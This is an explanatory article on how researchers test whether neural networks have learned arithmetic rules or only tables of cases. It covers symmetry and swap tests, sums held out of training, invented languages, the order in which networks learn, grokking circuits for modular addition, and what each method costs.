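Adding more symmetries doesn't help if a faulty system satisfies them all. The procedure that adds without carrying passes three of the four checks and fails only on shifts such as the one from 29+33, which it gets wrong as 52, to 30+32, which it gets right as 62. If a system passes the last two checks on every pair, including pairs with numbers as large as the sums themselves, it gets every sum right. This is because repeated shifts turn 27+35 into 28+34 and eventually into 62+0, which must be 62. A tester who checks only a sample of the pairs can still miss a few wrong entries.

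A correct table of cases passes every test within its range, so the tester also has to try cases beyond that range. Long random sums do this for addition, and four-step problems did it for the model that Yao and colleagues trained. The four-step problems revealed a weakness that reordering the three-step problems could not.

The test also needs control items. Swapping the numbers in 35−27 must change the answer from 8 to −8, but a program that sorts the numbers before every calculation will give the same answer both times. The model must also answer the control items correctly, because random answers would change too.

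The tester should also use transformations that the developer is unlikely to have prepared for. Option order is now a poor choice because it is well known and several methods address it directly. Yao and colleagues trained on reordered and irrelevant statements but left paraphrasing for later work, so paraphrases would be a fairer test of their model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have learned the rule or to have only practiced on reordered questions. If a model with the rule passes a reordering test 95% of the time and a model that only practiced passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 51%. The tester then adds a second test, made of paraphrases and control items that neither model has seen. If the model with the rule passes this test 90% of the time and the other passes 30% of the time, a second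 pass raises the probability from 51% to 76%.

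## Evidence from held-out cases and from inside the model

Symmetry tests alone can't tell a rule from a correct table of cases. To tell them apart, researchers can control which cases the model sees in training or look at the calculations inside it.

### A hole in the addition table

The 10,000 sums from 0+0 to 99+99 form a square grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Hu and colleagues removed a smaller square from the middle, the 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. They trained GPT-2 on the rest of the grid and tested it on the missing sums. A model that has learned to add should get these right, while one that relies on similar cases should do well near the edges of the removed square, where it has seen neighbors such as 39+50, and badly in the middle.

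GPT-2 did badly in the middle. Lack of data doesn't explain this, because after training on a random 70% of the grid it got all the other sums right. It also got the missing sums right when the hole was half as wide, presumably because each was close to a sum it had trained on. Success on a small hole is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a rule.

The position of the hole matters too. This one is centered on 50+50, so it contains both 43+56 and 56+43, and the model can't get either from a memorized answer to the other. If the hole covered first numbers from 20 to 40 and second numbers from 60 to 80, all the swapped sums would still be in the training data. A model could then fill the hole by swapping the two numbers and looking up the sum in a memorized table.

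Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out the column addition before answering. The large hole shrank to two triangles. The model could now add 42 and 43 but almost always failed on sums like 47+48. Both sums have 4+4 in the tens column, but 47+48 also carries a 1, and every sum that needs 4+4+1 in that column was in the missing square. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model was reproducing steps from its training data. But a column-adding procedure with no entry for 4+4+1 would fail on the same sums. There are only 200 single-column steps (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry), few enough to count as unit rules by the researchers' own definition.

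The results for larger models are mixed. Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch on sums in base 9, got 30% right inside the hole, compared with 92% when the missing sums were scattered at random. The pretrained version showed no obvious drop in accuracy inside the hole after further training, but a drop appeared when letters replaced the digits. GPT-3.5 got 97.5% right inside a hole of about 90,000 base-9 sums, compared with 99.98% for scattered ones. Hu and colleagues take even this gap as a sign of case-based reasoning. The gap is probably real, but a score of 97.5% so far from any training example is hard to explain with a table of cases.

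Later work shows that a learner can fail on held-out cases because of which cases were held out. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, studied modular addition with kernel methods, which are simpler than neural networks. After training on a random half of the sums modulo 61, their method got all the others right. But when they held out only the 61 doubles, such as 27+27, it got none of them right. Removing one more random sum from the training data raised accuracy on the held-out sums to 98% with one version of the method, but removing a sum together with its swapped version didn't help.

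The method got stuck as long as every training sum still had its mirror image. Whether a tester would have concluded that the learner had a rule or a table therefore depended on the split. Hu and colleagues' main square also has this mirror symmetry, which may have contributed to their hole. But transformers may not share the weakness, and randomly placed squares also produced holes.

Hu and colleagues had more success when they taught the rule directly. They put a short program for column addition in the prompt and trained GPT-3.5 to quote each line before carrying it out. After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, the model added 12-digit numbers with more than 95% accuracy. Some of the errors were copying mistakes, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one. Yan and colleagues had found that explaining the rule without such training usually made results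 worse.

### Rules invented for the test

A tester who can't control the training data can invent a rule that is unlikely to be in it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described made-up languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen without giving any examples of correct output. A "stochastic parrot" is a model that only recombines patterns from its training text.

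One experiment used three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second also listed pairs of letters that are rare in English, but still asked for an English story. The third described those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. A model that merely echoes its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally often in the second and third stories. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the stories that came from the list:

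| Model | No list | List, English story | List, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, used almost no rare pairs in any of the stories.

This is easy to satisfy, because a random string of rare pairs would also score well. The translation tasks were harder, but some models still matched the answer key exactly, even on a task where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Stored translations can't easily explain that result, and a search of several large training sets found nothing relevant.

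The models received these rules in words, so the study tests whether they can follow a new rule, not whether they would discover one from examples. A model could pass this test and still add by looking up cases.

### Learning to add from the left

Researchers who train a network from scratch can also watch what it learns first. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers, such as 349+102+382+907=1740. Children learn to start with the units, because carries move to the left. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, even when they had to write the answer backward, starting with the units, which should have favored the children's method.

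The likely reason is statistical. A large hundreds digit in one number makes a large thousands digit in the answer more likely, so the network can learn from that hundreds digit immediately. The units digit of one number alone gives no information about the units digit of the answer, because the other three numbers could change it to anything. It helps only when combined with the carry. For example, if one number ends in 9 and nothing is carried, the other three must end in 0 and the answer must end in 9. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks mostly failed to learn the lower digits.

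Co-author Yiqiao Zhong described the work in a February 2026 blog post. The networks' errors formed a bell curve around the right answer, and the curve narrowed during training, as if the networks first found the answer's rough size and then refined it. Zhong concludes that transformers "are not rule learners" unless their training data include carefully designed reasoning.

Failing swap tests doesn't seem to prove that a network has stored a table of cases. The networks trained on only a million of the trillion sums of this kind, yet their errors eventually fell to about zero, so they can't have stored the answers. A half-trained network would get the size right and the last digits wrong, so it could fail many swap tests without having stored any of the sums.

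### How a network came to add with waves

Looking inside a network can show what it is computing even while its answers are still wrong. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where 100+20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the unseen sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

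The finished network adds a and b in four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle by multiplying it by w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the total angle, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise.
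4. It adds up the scores for several values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one wave, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. For k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

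Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. The results got worse when they deleted any of the five waves and slightly better when they deleted everything else.

They then used the waves to reconstruct how training had progressed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it built up the wave method, but its results on unseen sums hardly improved. Over the next 4,600 passes, a training penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on unseen sums finally jumped. The network had therefore contained both a table and a growing rule for thousands of passes, when a tester who saw only its answers would have detected only the table.

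*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also analyzes training on modular addition as a competition between a mechanism that memorizes and one that generalizes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the wave method in a network that generates images of the answers, so the method isn't limited to transformers that read numbers as symbols.

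### Two networks with the same answers

Networks that give identical answers can calculate them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. Both got every sum right, so both would pass every swap test.

One used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock because it adds angles. The other, the Pizza, also puts the numbers on a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 5, of 2 and 4, and of 7 and 11 all lie on the line from 3 to 9, and each pair adds up to 6 on the clock. To get the sum, the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

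This fails for numbers on opposite sides. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. The network avoids this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 33% of the sums right, and with three it got 91%.

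To tell the methods apart, Zhong and colleagues measured whether a small change to the first number's internal representation affects an answer's score in the same way as a small change to the second's. This measure of symmetry was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network. The Clock's figure is low because the network multiplies quantities that represent the two numbers. In a product such as 3×5, raising the 3 by one adds 5, while raising the 5 by one adds only 3. The product is still the same in either order, so the low figure doesn't mean that the Clock gives one number more weight.

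Many networks used neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm underlies the networks' different methods.

Even this kind of network can fail on sums left out of training. Hu and colleagues repeated the training setup of Zhong and colleagues five times, but left out a square containing about 8% of the sums. The networks again failed on some of the missing sums, although the same setup gives perfect accuracy when the missing sums are scattered. Accuracy alone can't show whether the networks learned faulty circles or something else.

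### Ordinary addition, part lookup and part estimate

Carries make ordinary addition awkward for a model that writes its answer from left to right. In 44444+55556, the first digit of the answer depends on the last column, because the carry passes through all five columns. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained two-layer transformers that handle these carries and get at least 99.9999% of sums right.

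Before outputting any digits, these networks look up each pair of digits and sort it into one of three groups. A total of 10 or more means a definite carry, 9 means a carry only if one arrives from the right, and 8 or less means no carry. The networks then combine the results to compute where carries happen, so they follow a rule built out of small tables. Quirke and colleagues confirmed these steps by disabling parts of the network and checking which answers went wrong.

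An earlier one-layer network got about 99% of sums right but failed when a carry had to pass through many columns. A carry passes through all five columns in fewer than one random sum in 20,000, so a swap test on 300 random pairs would probably not include such a sum. A tester who knows how the network works knows which sums to try.

The arithmetic shortcuts that Nikankin and colleagues found in four large language models can be very narrow. One neuron mainly raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05", and they classify it as a shortcut for results between 4 and 6.

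In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced addition in a large language model and found two mechanisms working in parallel. As Zhao and colleagues summarize the result, one represents the rough size of the answer and the other works out the units digit. For 27+35, the first might narrow the answer to between 57 and 66. The second looks up 7+5, which gives a units digit of 2, so the answer must be 62.

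The lookup is a table, but its 100 entries for last digits serve every sum, so the model doesn't need an entry for 27+35. Together, the lookup and the estimate form a procedure that can handle sums the model has never seen. The procedure isn't a rule for every valid input, because the estimate has to be accurate to within a range of ten. That is feasible for two-digit numbers, but for 20-digit numbers, an estimate that accurate would already contain nearly all of the answer.

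Such a model could pass or fail a swap test. One wrong entry in its table of last digits could make it fail on many pairs at once, as it would for a column adder. If its estimate is slightly too low, the model will answer 52, as would a column adder that fails to carry. Neither the failed pair nor the wrong answer would show which method the model was using.

### Keeping track of the order

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found signs that a model can give the same answer regardless of the order of a problem's statements, yet represent those orders differently.

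Each problem lists rules such as F(3)=7 and G(7)=−2, mixed with similar rules that aren't needed, and asks for G(F(3)). The answer is −2 whatever order the rules are listed in. Tao gave each model 100 problems, each in the same 50 orders, recorded the model's internal activations before it answered, and averaged them separately for each order. Tao then compared how far apart these averages were with how much the activations varied between problems in the same order.

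Models that represented the orders more distinctly tended to solve more problems. The rank correlation was 0.86 for two-step problems with four unneeded chains of rules, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven, and 0.62 for three-step problems. The three-step correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size.

A model may need to represent where each rule is in order to find it. That would fit the results, but the study shows only a correlation. The measure may also pick up superficial differences in position, and some of the models are closely related. Still, if a model represents two orders of the rules differently, its answers do not necessarily depend on the order.

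Another internal test is whether training on one case improves the model's answer to its symmetric counterpart. In *Loss Landscape Geometry and the Learning of Symmetries*, Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026) applied this test to networks that predict how fluids flow. Rotating the whole flow by 90 degrees should rotate the prediction with it, but for one kind of flow the rotation made the error thousands of times larger. For these flows, training on the original would also have had little effect on the prediction for the rotated version. The networks had apparently learned the two separately, although the same physics governs both.

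### What each method costs

| Method | What the tester needs | Main cost | Models in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding cases | Control of the training data | A new training run for each hole | GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 |
| Inventing rules | Access to a chatbot | Writing rules and scoring answers | Open and closed language models |
| Watching the order of learning | Control of training | Repeated tests during training | 10 million to 1 billion parameters |
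| Tracing a circuit fully | The network's weights | Months or weeks of expert work for a new circuit | One- and two-layer transformers |
| Comparing representations | Internal activations | 5,000 prompts per model and setting | Open models, 1–8 billion parameters |
| Measuring influence between twins | Weights and gradients | Solving very large systems of equations | 5 and 13 million parameters |

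The time given for tracing a circuit is a rough guess, because Nanda and colleagues say only that their analysis took significant manual effort. They add that larger models use more and bigger circuits, so the work would have to be automated. By contrast, Zhong reports that each of the small training runs cost little on Google Colab, a service that rents out computers.

An outsider testing a closed model can usually only invent new rules. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which is how Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, but customers can't remove sums that the model saw in its original training. The company can look inside the model, but to withhold cases from a full-sized model, it would have to find and delete them from an enormous amount of text and then retrain the model from scratch.
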